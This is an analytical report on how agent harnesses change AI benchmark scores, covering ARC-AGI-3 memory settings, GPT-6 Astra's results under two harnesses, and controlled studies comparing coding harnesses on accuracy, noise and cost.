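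The other result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for the variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a faster algorithm, whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

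| | Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Exponential Time Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Model | unnamed, non-public Anthropic model | internal Claude research model |
| Harness | PSI's own research system | not described |
| Reported effort | complete proof on the third day | 14 million output tokens |
| Human role | Turturean reviewed the paper | none in finding the core algorithm |

The evidence doesn't support crediting the first result to PSI's system or the second to the model alone. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that he doesn't know what role PSI's harness played compared with the model. He was surprised that OpenAI's large release of solved problems a few weeks earlier didn't include his conjecture, since he assumed the company had tried it. If OpenAI had tried it, PSI's success could be evidence that its harness helped, but PSI also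 used a different model.

"No human input" also doesn't rule out a harness. Even with a context window of a million tokens, as in DeepSeek-V4, a model would need compaction or many separate runs to write 14 million tokens, and some software probably managed that process. The amount of computation may not have been large. At the $4 per million tokens that Moonshot charges for Kimi K2.6, that much output would cost $56. But Anthropic's model probably costs far more to run, and the 14 million tokens may not include unsuccessful runs.

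In an earlier case, which Anthropic described in more detail, an unreleased Claude model found a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The model worked in the company's coding harness, Claude Code, and used 31 million output tokens over two sessions. It first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. A staff member without mathematical training contributed little beyond encouragement.

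The subagents may explain the success, but a single agent might also have succeeded on a second attempt. The model coordinated the subagents itself, so even this apparent benefit of the system depended on an ability of the model. Testing whether the subagents helped would require running the same model on the same problem several times, with and without them, and giving both versions the same number of tokens.

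## How can a harness change the score of an unchanged model?

A model's weights stay fixed while it works, so later prompts must include anything it has learned about a task. A harness that loses this information, or parses the model's replies incorrectly, lowers the score. The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of AI reasoning. The foundation has run the same model on the same games in two harnesses and found score gaps of up to 80 percentage points. Researchers have made similar comparisons with coding agents.

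### One turn of an agent

When an agent plays a game on a grid of coloured squares, for example, the harness starts each turn by building a prompt from standing instructions, the current board and a record of earlier moves. The model can't use anything the harness leaves out, and how the harness presents the board also matters. The Duck, which led ARC Prize's competition for open-source agents in June, gives its model a picture of the board, the same board as text, and a tool for zooming in on a region (ARC Prize, 2026).

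Next, the harness calls the model, usually over the internet. Calls can time out or exceed a provider's traffic limit, and a harness that gives up too early records a network fault as a failed task. Timeouts are more common at high reasoning effort, and ARC Prize sometimes has to omit a result because of them.

The harness then has to find the action in the model's reply. According to *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, ARC Prize's own harness accepts either plain text that names an available action or structured data containing exactly one action. A click also needs two whole numbers from 0 to 63. A strict harness can reject a good move because of a missing bracket, while a lenient one can pick the wrong action from a reply that mentions several. Some harnesses repair malformed replies, and others ask the model again.

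Carrying out a model's action is simple in a game, where the worst outcome is usually a wasted move. But a coding agent's command can hang, delete files or, as in Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiments, use up the machine's memory.

The harness then stores the result. If it stores only the new board, the model has no record on later turns of why it made the move. If it stores everything, the record soon outgrows the context window, and the harness has to shorten it. The Duck drops the oldest messages, which may be the ones in which the model inferred the rules. A summary produced by compaction can omit a detail that matters later or preserve a mistake. A third approach keeps the whole history in a file outside the prompt, but this helps only if the model reads the relevant part. The agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) keeps files of confirmed rules,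 rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts.

Finally, the harness controls when a run ends. If it ends the run too early, the model fails a task it could have completed, as when two harnesses ended a web task because GPT-6 Astra had asked the user for help. Letting a run continue too long wastes money on an agent that keeps repeating the same steps.

A more elaborate harness isn't always better. The Duck's developers, Tufa Labs, found that hand-crafted tools made their model play worse. The third-place entry could generate several candidate moves and choose among them, but its best run had these features turned off.

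### The games and their scoring

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to discover by trying things. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

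*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides its games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The ARC Prize Foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and another 55, which it guards more closely, for its competition. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed.

The score depends on the number of actions. Reasoning and tool calls inside the agent don't count. For each level, the score is

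(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the median number among the people who completed the level. (The foundation caps the ratio h/a at 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate.) Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15.

An agent that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25 per cent. One that matches the baseline but gets stuck after three levels scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent. The baseline is demanding for people too. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

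This formula penalises forgetting heavily. An agent that has to rediscover what a button does uses extra actions, and squaring the ratio magnifies the loss. The foundation also ends a run once the agent has taken five times the human number of actions on a level, so the agent scores nothing for that level or any after it. When the benchmark came out, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent.

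### The two settings OpenAI changed

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed low for months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out why two models had both scored below half a per cent. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, traced much of the model's confusion to how ARC Prize's harness handled memory.

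The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still read its past moves and its brief notes on them, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The first setting, retained reasoning, keeps the private reasoning in the conversation.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 squares, so the history could hold at most 42 boards, even at one character per square. The foundation mentions one level that takes about 50 actions, so the harness would drop an agent's first moves before the agent finished that level. The second setting, compaction, summarizes the history instead.

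With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The model also wrote a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before each move. OpenAI gives no separate score for each setting, so their relative importance is unknown. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with retained reasoning, so the foundation's harness had removed something the model had learned to rely on in training. Kim, Choi and colleagues created a similar mismatch in their household-chores experiment.

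A harness designed for these games raised the score much further. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.4 per cent in Schema on the same public games. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the team reran games that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better result. Even so, OpenAI's fix to the model's memory had closed less than half of the gap between 13 and 95 per cent.

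### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, the foundation tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games in two ways. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The table gives the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with costs rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

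| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. Every adapter run cost less than the cheapest Standard run. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens in the adapter. More reasoning lowered the cost in the adapter, probably because better plans need fewer actions and each action can require another call to the model.

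The harness effect is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. The differences among the adapter scores mean little because the foundation runs each configuration only once and all six scores are close to the maximum.

In the Standard harness, Astra did worse at low reasoning effort than with reasoning off. This may be because a model with reasoning off has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking would move into private reasoning, which the harness discards. If so, visible replies should be longer in the runs with reasoning off, which someone could check in the replays.

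### Separating the model from the harness

Many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this comparison changes both the model and the harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. The next table separates the model from the harness, using only results from the semi-private games.

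| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | no published score |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Replacing Sol with Astra under the Standard harness added 55 points. Moving Astra to the adapter added another 37, nearly the largest gain possible because the score can't exceed 100.

Some of the 55 points may come from Astra's skill at writing notes, which reduces how much it loses when the harness discards its reasoning. The foundation noticed that Astra's notes were unusually dense and precise. Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the exact order of its next moves.

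ARC Prize's *Results* lists only the 7.8 per cent for Sol. Sol's 38.3 per cent can't replace the missing score, because OpenAI measured it on the public games, and scores can't be reliably converted between the public and semi-private sets. The foundation's original paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, while its current testing policy describes them as harder.

Sol's missing score in the adapter would show whether the harness's effect depends on the model. If Sol scored 45 per cent, the adapter would raise both models' scores by 37 points, and the effects of model and harness would add up. If Sol scored 20 per cent, the adapter would add 12 points for Sol and 37 for Astra, and switching from Sol to Astra would add 80 points with the adapter, compared with 55 without it.

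Newer models have scores in both harnesses. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the Standard scores for three of them, and the adapter scores in the column below are the foundation's own. The foundation's list does not label the harness for Claude Fable 5.2, but its 97.7 per cent is presumably an adapter score, since the model scored 81.2 per cent in the Standard harness.

| Model | Standard | Adapter | Difference |
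|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 17 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 points |

These models' scores span 31 points with the Standard harness, where Claude ranks first, but less than 3 points with the adapter, where GPT-6.2 ranks first. Much of this pattern comes from the 100 per cent ceiling, because a model that starts at 81 per cent can gain at most 19 points.

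### Which score is the model's?

Neither score belongs to the weights alone, since the Standard harness is also a harness. The dispute is over which conditions are more informative.

The foundation wants to measure a model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of the people who built a system for its games. To show how easily the two can be confused, it released a harness that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human solutions. It also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and tested them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0 per cent on another. The foundation concluded that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games.

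Later evidence weakens that conclusion. The foundation's 2026 competition used hidden games, and Tufa Labs won it with 72.6 per cent, according to Faisal. Frieder's system reached 75.6 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. Systems built for ARC-AGI-3 can therefore handle new games of the same kind. Some of these gains may come from training, though, since one of Frieder's submissions used weights that he had trained further with reinforcement learning. The foundation's broader objection still holds, because success on these games doesn't show that a system would adapt to a different kind of task.

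The objection doesn't apply to retained reasoning and compaction, which contain no knowledge of the games. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted this after OpenAI published its results. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

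The foundation's better argument is that it can compare models from several companies under identical conditions only if it doesn't use each company's own memory system. But an identical interface can affect models differently. For example, discarding private reasoning does more harm to a model that keeps its plans there than to one that writes them in its visible reply. The Decoder also describes a disagreement over whether the foundation tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

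OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings a company uses to train and deploy its model, because customers get the model with those settings. This argument is convincing for anyone deciding what to buy. TNW objects that OpenAI sells a model, while the 99.9 per cent score came from an assembled system. That objection has limited force because any developer can switch on the system's features, but it applies to customers who leave them off.

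The comparison with people also favours the adapter, because human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. They had no notepad or code tools, which is a good reason to keep such tools out of the official test. The foundation believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games even in the Standard harness. It now publishes both scores with labels, and it expects the best general ideas from harnesses to be built into the models, as step-by-step reasoning was.

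### The 99.95 per cent result with Opus 5

*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, by the team behind the open-source agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, reports an even larger harness effect. It compares the team's score of 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with the model's official 30.16 per cent and attributes the difference to the harness.

The two scores almost certainly come from different games. The team reports running 25 games, the size of the public set, while the semi-private set behind the official score has 55. Custom harnesses on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also use the public games. The 70-point difference therefore can't be used to measure the harness effect.

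The harness also gives Opus 5 tools that the official test withholds. It saves every board in a log file. The model searches the log, writes and runs its own programs, and puts its next moves in another file. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. If the model doesn't write down any moves, the harness reminds it to. The team describes this as the minimal harness that developers use in production, but the published code includes tools and rules from PRO-LONG, a harness whose developers helped the foundation test ARC-AGI-3 early on. The agent is adapted to these games, although the toolkit used to build it is general.

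The result shows that Opus 5 can complete every public game when it has a searchable history and can run code. TNW reports that the model also cleared every level in a harness from Nvidia. A very large harness effect is also plausible, given Sol's rise from 13 to 95 per cent on the public games. To measure the effect for Opus 5, someone would have to run the model in the Standard harness on the same 25 games.

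## How large is the harness effect in controlled comparisons?

ARC-AGI-3 is unusual because its standard harness discards reasoning that some models depend on. About a dozen studies have similarly kept the model fixed and changed the harness on programming, research and office tasks, and they found differences ranging from about one point to more than 40. The results vary mostly because the studies compared different harnesses, models and limits. General-purpose harnesses that work properly and have enough room in the context window usually score within a few points of each other, a gap that is hard to distinguish from chance, though their costs differ more.

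### Studies that found large effects

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) publishes the accuracy and price of many agents. Gundlach and colleagues' essay *Just a Wrapper?* analyses its results for 18 models on eight benchmarks, in fields including software, web browsing and scientific research. Each benchmark typically has a specialist harness designed for its tasks and HAL's generalist harness, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code.

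A regression that predicted each score from the benchmark and the price of the run explained about 52 per cent of the variation. Adding the identity of the harness improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. The method favours the harness in two ways. Larger models usually cost more, so holding the price fixed removes part of the model's effect. Most specialist harnesses also appear on only one benchmark, so the regression can fit each of them to that benchmark, while each model gets a single coefficient for all eight benchmarks.

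Some individual models show very large gaps between harnesses. Zhang and colleagues report from HAL's data that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent of a small set of software bugs in the specialist harness SWE-agent and 34 per cent in the generalist one. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the gap was nearly 48 points. Changing the harness can also change how models rank. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, a pair of models had only about a 58 per cent chance of keeping its order when the harness changed. Gundlach and colleagues call their study a first pass and warn that some specialist harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that one early scaffold, LATS, had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10, but scaffolds have become much more complex since then.

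*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of seven harnesses and ten models on 274 tasks from business, research and software work. A program checks the files each agent leaves behind and gives partial credit. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. One cause was that Qwen called tools that didn't exist in Goose. It made 69 such calls in the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, 68 of them to read files. Other models read the files through the shell instead.

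The gap between the best and worst harness overstates the typical difference because it compares the extremes of seven noisy scores. Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, and their 95 per cent interval for a difference between two harnesses extends about 3.5 points either way. That implies a standard error of about 1.8 points for a difference and 1.3 for a single score. Seven random draws span 2.7 standard deviations on average, so seven equally good harnesses would still show a gap of about 3.4 points. One harness, Nanobot, came last for six of the ten models. Without it, the gaps for the three GPT-5.6 models shrink to about 3 points.

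Yao and colleagues also tested whether choosing a separate harness for each model improves results. They chose the harnesses using some of the tasks and measured the benefit on the others. Compared with using one good harness for all the models, choosing separately changed the mean score by only 0.14 points, though it raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points.

### The Binding Constraint Thesis

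Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect large harness effects. A model learns the results of its actions only through the harness, so they compare the harness to a controller such as a thermostat, which measures the result of each action and adjusts the next one. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but in their view the harness determines how the system responds to a mistake.

The Binding Constraint Thesis holds that scores on long tasks often vary at least as much between harnesses as between comparable frontier models. Testing each model with each harness would refute the thesis if scores varied more between comparable models than between harnesses. One objection is that a model with shell access can rerun tests, reread a file or check its own work without being told to, so recovery from mistakes is partly an ability of the model.

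The study tested the thesis with three models and three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The minimal harness could neither retry nor shorten a long history. The improved one could do both, and the full one also made the agent check its work and could restore an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
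|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Going from the minimal to the full harness added 8.5 to 13 points, while models in the same harness differed by at most 5 points. Variance averaged 18.5 between harnesses and 2.4 between models, a ratio of 7.8. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that this ratio holds elsewhere. They chose the three models for their similar scores on a coding leaderboard.

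They also count six ranking reversals out of a possible nine. Two of the six depend on the improved harness, where Kimi led GPT-5.4 by one success in 200 attempts.

### Studies that found small effects

METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% reliability. Critics had suggested that its simple harnesses understated what models could do, so in February 2026 it compared those harnesses with two commercial products. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop of actions and results. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and has other copies of the model rate them.

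METR then resampled its results many times to see how often each harness would score higher. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. The commercial products may be poorly suited to METR's tests because they are designed to work with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although no user was there.

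*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) compared three harnesses on 642 long programming tasks, using three open-weight models. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for a weaker model, Inkling. The 95 per cent interval for Inkling's gap is 4.7 to 10.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GLM and Kimi solved at least 95 per cent of the tasks in every harness, which left little room for a difference.

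*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether models do better in their developer's own harness than in deepagents, an open-source harness that works with any company's models. The 80 tasks were private or newer than the models' training data, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. Each task was run twice. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8 per cent in Anthropic's harness and 50.0 per cent in deepagents, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6 per cent in OpenAI's harness and 54.4 per cent in deepagents. The 95 per cent intervals for the difference between the developer's harness and deepagents run from −10.0 to +7.5 points for Claude and from −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT. The study therefore found no advantage for the developers' harnesses, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a fairly large one.

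Three smaller comparisons also found mostly small harness effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and found gaps of 0 to 8 points, most too small to distinguish from chance. The research centre imec found that three unmodified harnesses differed by only two or three solved tasks. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests programming for business software, reports no significant difference between Claude Code and GitHub Copilot with the same model, but significant differences between models in the same harness.

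### How much a rerun changes

If an agent has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, two runs with the same model and harness will give different results half the time. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a finding by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus that scores from ten runs of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified could differ by up to 6 points. Many published harness effects are no larger than that, and most come from single runs.

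Liu and Han therefore used reruns as their yardstick. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness that gives the model only a shell. They repeated the run for every model in at least one harness, and for five models in all three. Their main tests were the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified and, for four of the models, 445 easier ones. On the hard tasks, they counted how often the outcome differed between two runs:

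| What changed between the runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

Some of the differences between runs in different harnesses are due to chance, so the harness itself seems to have changed few outcomes. Liu and Han also checked whether each harness reliably did better on particular tasks. For two Qwen models, they found 12 cases in which one harness succeeded at a task and another failed in both runs. The same harness succeeded both times in five cases, and the successful harness changed in the other seven. When they compared the two models in the same way, the same model succeeded both times in 10 of 15 cases.

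On the larger set, eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses with the same model were almost certainly smaller than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This counts against the controller theory, because mini-SWE-agent does very little controlling. It cannot shorten a long history, and the model must find and correct its own mistakes through the shell.

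The result also held for a frontier model. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in each of three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent, and 38 with OpenCode. On the easier tasks, Claude Code led by about 2 points, but the lead was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Some pairings still showed large effects. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, apparently because it doesn't continue a reply that reaches the length limit. That happened in 34 runs, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode instead led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs on the hard tasks, but by less than 2 points on the easier ones.

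Small samples can hide effects as well as create them. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a real 13-point difference only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference four times in five. Even with 445 tasks, one run can suggest a harness effect that another doesn't show. In DeepSeek's first run on the larger set, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other, but in the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points.

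### Faulty connections and tight limits

Gaps of 30 or 40 points are too large to be luck, and some of them come from the way testers connect a harness to a benchmark. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose assistants such as OpenClaw on 350 software bugs. These assistants normally reply with a message, but the benchmark needs a patch (a file listing the exact changes to the code), so an adapter translates between the two.

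OpenClaw and the model GLM 5.1 solved 19.3 per cent of the tasks with a bare adapter and 71.2 per cent with the full adapter, averaged over three runs. (These figures are from the current version of the paper. The earlier version gave 19.1 and 73.4 per cent.) The benchmark couldn't apply 69.1 per cent of the patches produced with the bare adapter. About 62 per cent of the rest were correct, compared with about 72 per cent for the full adapter. Most of the 52-point gap therefore came from the format of the answers.

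Once every harness had a full adapter, the gaps were smaller but still considerable. Seven harnesses scored between 62.9 and 73.1 per cent with GLM 5.1. With the cheaper Qwen 3.6-flash, OpenClaw scored 60.9 per cent and another harness, GenericAgent, scored 38.5. These scores are also averages of three runs, so a gap that large is unlikely to be luck.

The harness also matters more when the model's context window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two settings of one harness on 169 software bugs. The control kept the full conversation, while the alternative shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stopped making progress. With a context window of 20,480 tokens and eight minutes per attempt, the alternative raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. With a much larger window, the two settings performed about equally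 well on the same benchmark.

A tight step limit may also have increased the harness effect in the grid by Zhang and colleagues, which allowed at most 50 steps per task. In Liu and Han's tests on hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. A limit of 50 would have stopped many of those runs early and given an advantage to whichever harness wasted the fewest steps.

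How a study grades unfinished work can change its result. Arjmandi stopped every agent after 20 minutes and graded whatever code it had written. Claude reached that limit in 32 of 160 runs with deepagents but only once with Anthropic's harness. In 11 of the 32 runs, the code was already correct. If Arjmandi had counted every run that reached the limit as a failure, as an early plan proposed, the score for deepagents would have fallen from 50 to 43 per cent. Anthropic's harness would then have led by almost 6 points instead of trailing by one.

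### Specialist harnesses and different tasks

The HAL results mostly compare a specialist harness with a generalist one, whereas METR, Liu and Han, and Dan and colleagues compare harnesses that can all handle ordinary programming work. The larger gaps on HAL are therefore unsurprising. They show how much a poor match between harness and task can reduce performance, but they provide little evidence about the choice between two popular coding products.

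The kind of task can even reverse the result. Arjmandi's average for Claude Opus 4.8 combines two opposite effects. On 61 tasks from real software projects, Anthropic's harness trailed deepagents by 9.0 points. On 19 programming-contest problems, it led by 23.7. The weighted average is

(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.2

If half the tasks had been contest problems, Anthropic's harness would have led by about 7 points. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so the pattern needs a new test. GPT-5.5 solved every contest problem in both harnesses, so its results showed no sign of the pattern.

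Images seem to widen the gaps between harnesses. On 26 tasks involving pictures and other media, Yao and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored 72.7 in OpenClaw and 28.1 in Codex. On their general tasks, its scores in the two harnesses were only 2 points apart. Twenty-six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but a 45-point gap probably means that something in the pairing of Kimi K3 with Codex didn't work.

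### Models too similar to compare

The size of the harness effect relative to the model effect depends on which models a study includes. Zhang et al. and Dan et al. each tested three models in three harnesses. The total variance of the nine average scores was similar in the two studies (19.0 in one and 18.4 in the other), but the shares due to model and harness were almost exactly reversed.

| Share of the variance among the nine scores | Zhang and colleagues | Dan and colleagues |
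|---|---|---|
| Model | 3% | 80% |
| Harness | 88% | 9% |
| Interaction | 9% | 11% |

Zhang and colleagues used three closely matched models and one deliberately minimal harness. Dan and colleagues used three fully working harnesses and one clearly weaker model. The first design favours a larger harness effect and the second a larger model effect, which is what each study found. Model and harness also explain little of whether an individual attempt succeeds. In the data from Dan and colleagues, the task accounts for 32 per cent of the variation between success and failure, the model for 2.7 per cent and the harness for 0.3 per cent. The remaining 65 per cent is variation from run to run.

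*Harness-Bench* scores GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 on the same seven harnesses, and their averages are all between 67.3 and 67.5. The variances of each model's scores across the harnesses are 2.6, 2.1 and 6.4, which average to a harness variance of 3.7. The model variance is 0.9, calculated by taking the variance of the three models' scores within each harness and averaging over the seven harnesses. Replacing GLM-5.3 with the weaker Gemma-4-31B, which averages 57.2, would raise the model variance even though the other two models and the harnesses stay the same.

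| Models | Harness variance | Model variance | Harness variance ÷ model variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra, Luna and GLM-5.3 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Terra, Luna and Gemma | 4.6 | 25.3 | 0.2 |

The harness seems to matter four times as much as the model when the three models compared are similar, but including one weaker model in the group makes the model seem to matter more than five times as much as the harness, even though the harness variance hardly changed. The Binding Constraint Thesis can therefore be true for comparable models without establishing how much improvements in models contribute to progress.

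Noise makes the ratio even less stable. If two runs disagree on 7 to 13 per cent of tasks, as in Liu and Han's reruns, chance alone would produce a model variance of about 1.2 to 2.2 in a grid with 200 attempts per cell. Zhang and colleagues measured 2.4, so much of the model variance they divided the harness effect by could be noise, although the harness effect itself is too large to be mostly noise.

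### What a harness costs

Harnesses differ more consistently in cost than in accuracy, although the estimates vary widely. Unless noted, the table gives the cost of the most expensive harness divided by the cost of the cheapest, with the same model.

| Study | Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | price of equal accuracy, largest cases | about 100 |
| Vats and Golev | tokens per solved task | about 40 |
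| Yao and colleagues | price per task, eight models | 1.6 to 12 |
| Zheng and colleagues | price of the whole test, GLM 5.1 | 6 |
| Liu and Han | price per task, five models | 1.03 to 4 |
| Dan and colleagues | tokens per solved task, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 | 1.1 and 2 |
| Arjmandi | price per solved task, developer's harness against deepagents | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The 40-fold figure is probably an accounting error. Vats and Golev report that Goose with Qwen used about 28,000 tokens per solved task, solved 48 per cent of the tasks and took 18 turns on each, which works out at about 750 tokens per turn. But a harness normally sends its instructions, its tool descriptions and the whole history with every call, and in Liu and Han's tests even the sparsest harness used 800 tokens for instructions and tools alone. Goose's reported total therefore seems to leave out most of the text it sent. Vats and Golev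 list differences in token accounting as a possible cause. When Yao and colleagues counted tokens at the model provider's end, OpenCode used only 1.3 times as many as Goose.

Arjmandi made a different counting error and corrected it. Some software includes cached tokens in its count of input tokens, and some doesn't. These tokens are text the model has recently processed, and the provider charges less for them. Arjmandi's program added them in both cases, so a run with 1,000 input tokens could appear to have 1,950. In the first version of the paper, the cost ratios were 2.6 for Claude and 1.8 for GPT. The revised estimates are 1.3 to 1.6 for Claude and 1.2 for GPT. Claude's ratio is still uncertain because 58 runs ended without recording their usage. Depending on which harness those runs used, deepagents could have cost from 0.7 to 2.3 times as much as Anthropic's harness.

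Real differences in cost come mainly from resending text. If the instructions and tool descriptions take p tokens and each step adds s tokens to the history, then n steps without compaction require

np + sn(n − 1)/2

input tokens. The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the second grows with its square. In Liu and Han's tests, p was 16,600 for Claude Code and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens (an invented figure). With the 104 and 141 steps that DeepSeek-V4-Flash took, Claude Code would need 7.1 million input tokens and mini-SWE-agent 10.0 million. The harness with the shorter instructions uses more tokens because the model takes more steps in it. Liu and Han observed the same reversal with this model, though the difference in price was only about 4 per cent.

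The number of steps depends on the model and the task, so a cost ratio from one study may not hold in another. With GLM-5.3-Flash on hard software bugs, Liu and Han found that Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode. With the same model on general work, Yao and colleagues found that Claude Code cost one sixth as much as OpenCode. The two studies also used different versions of both harnesses.

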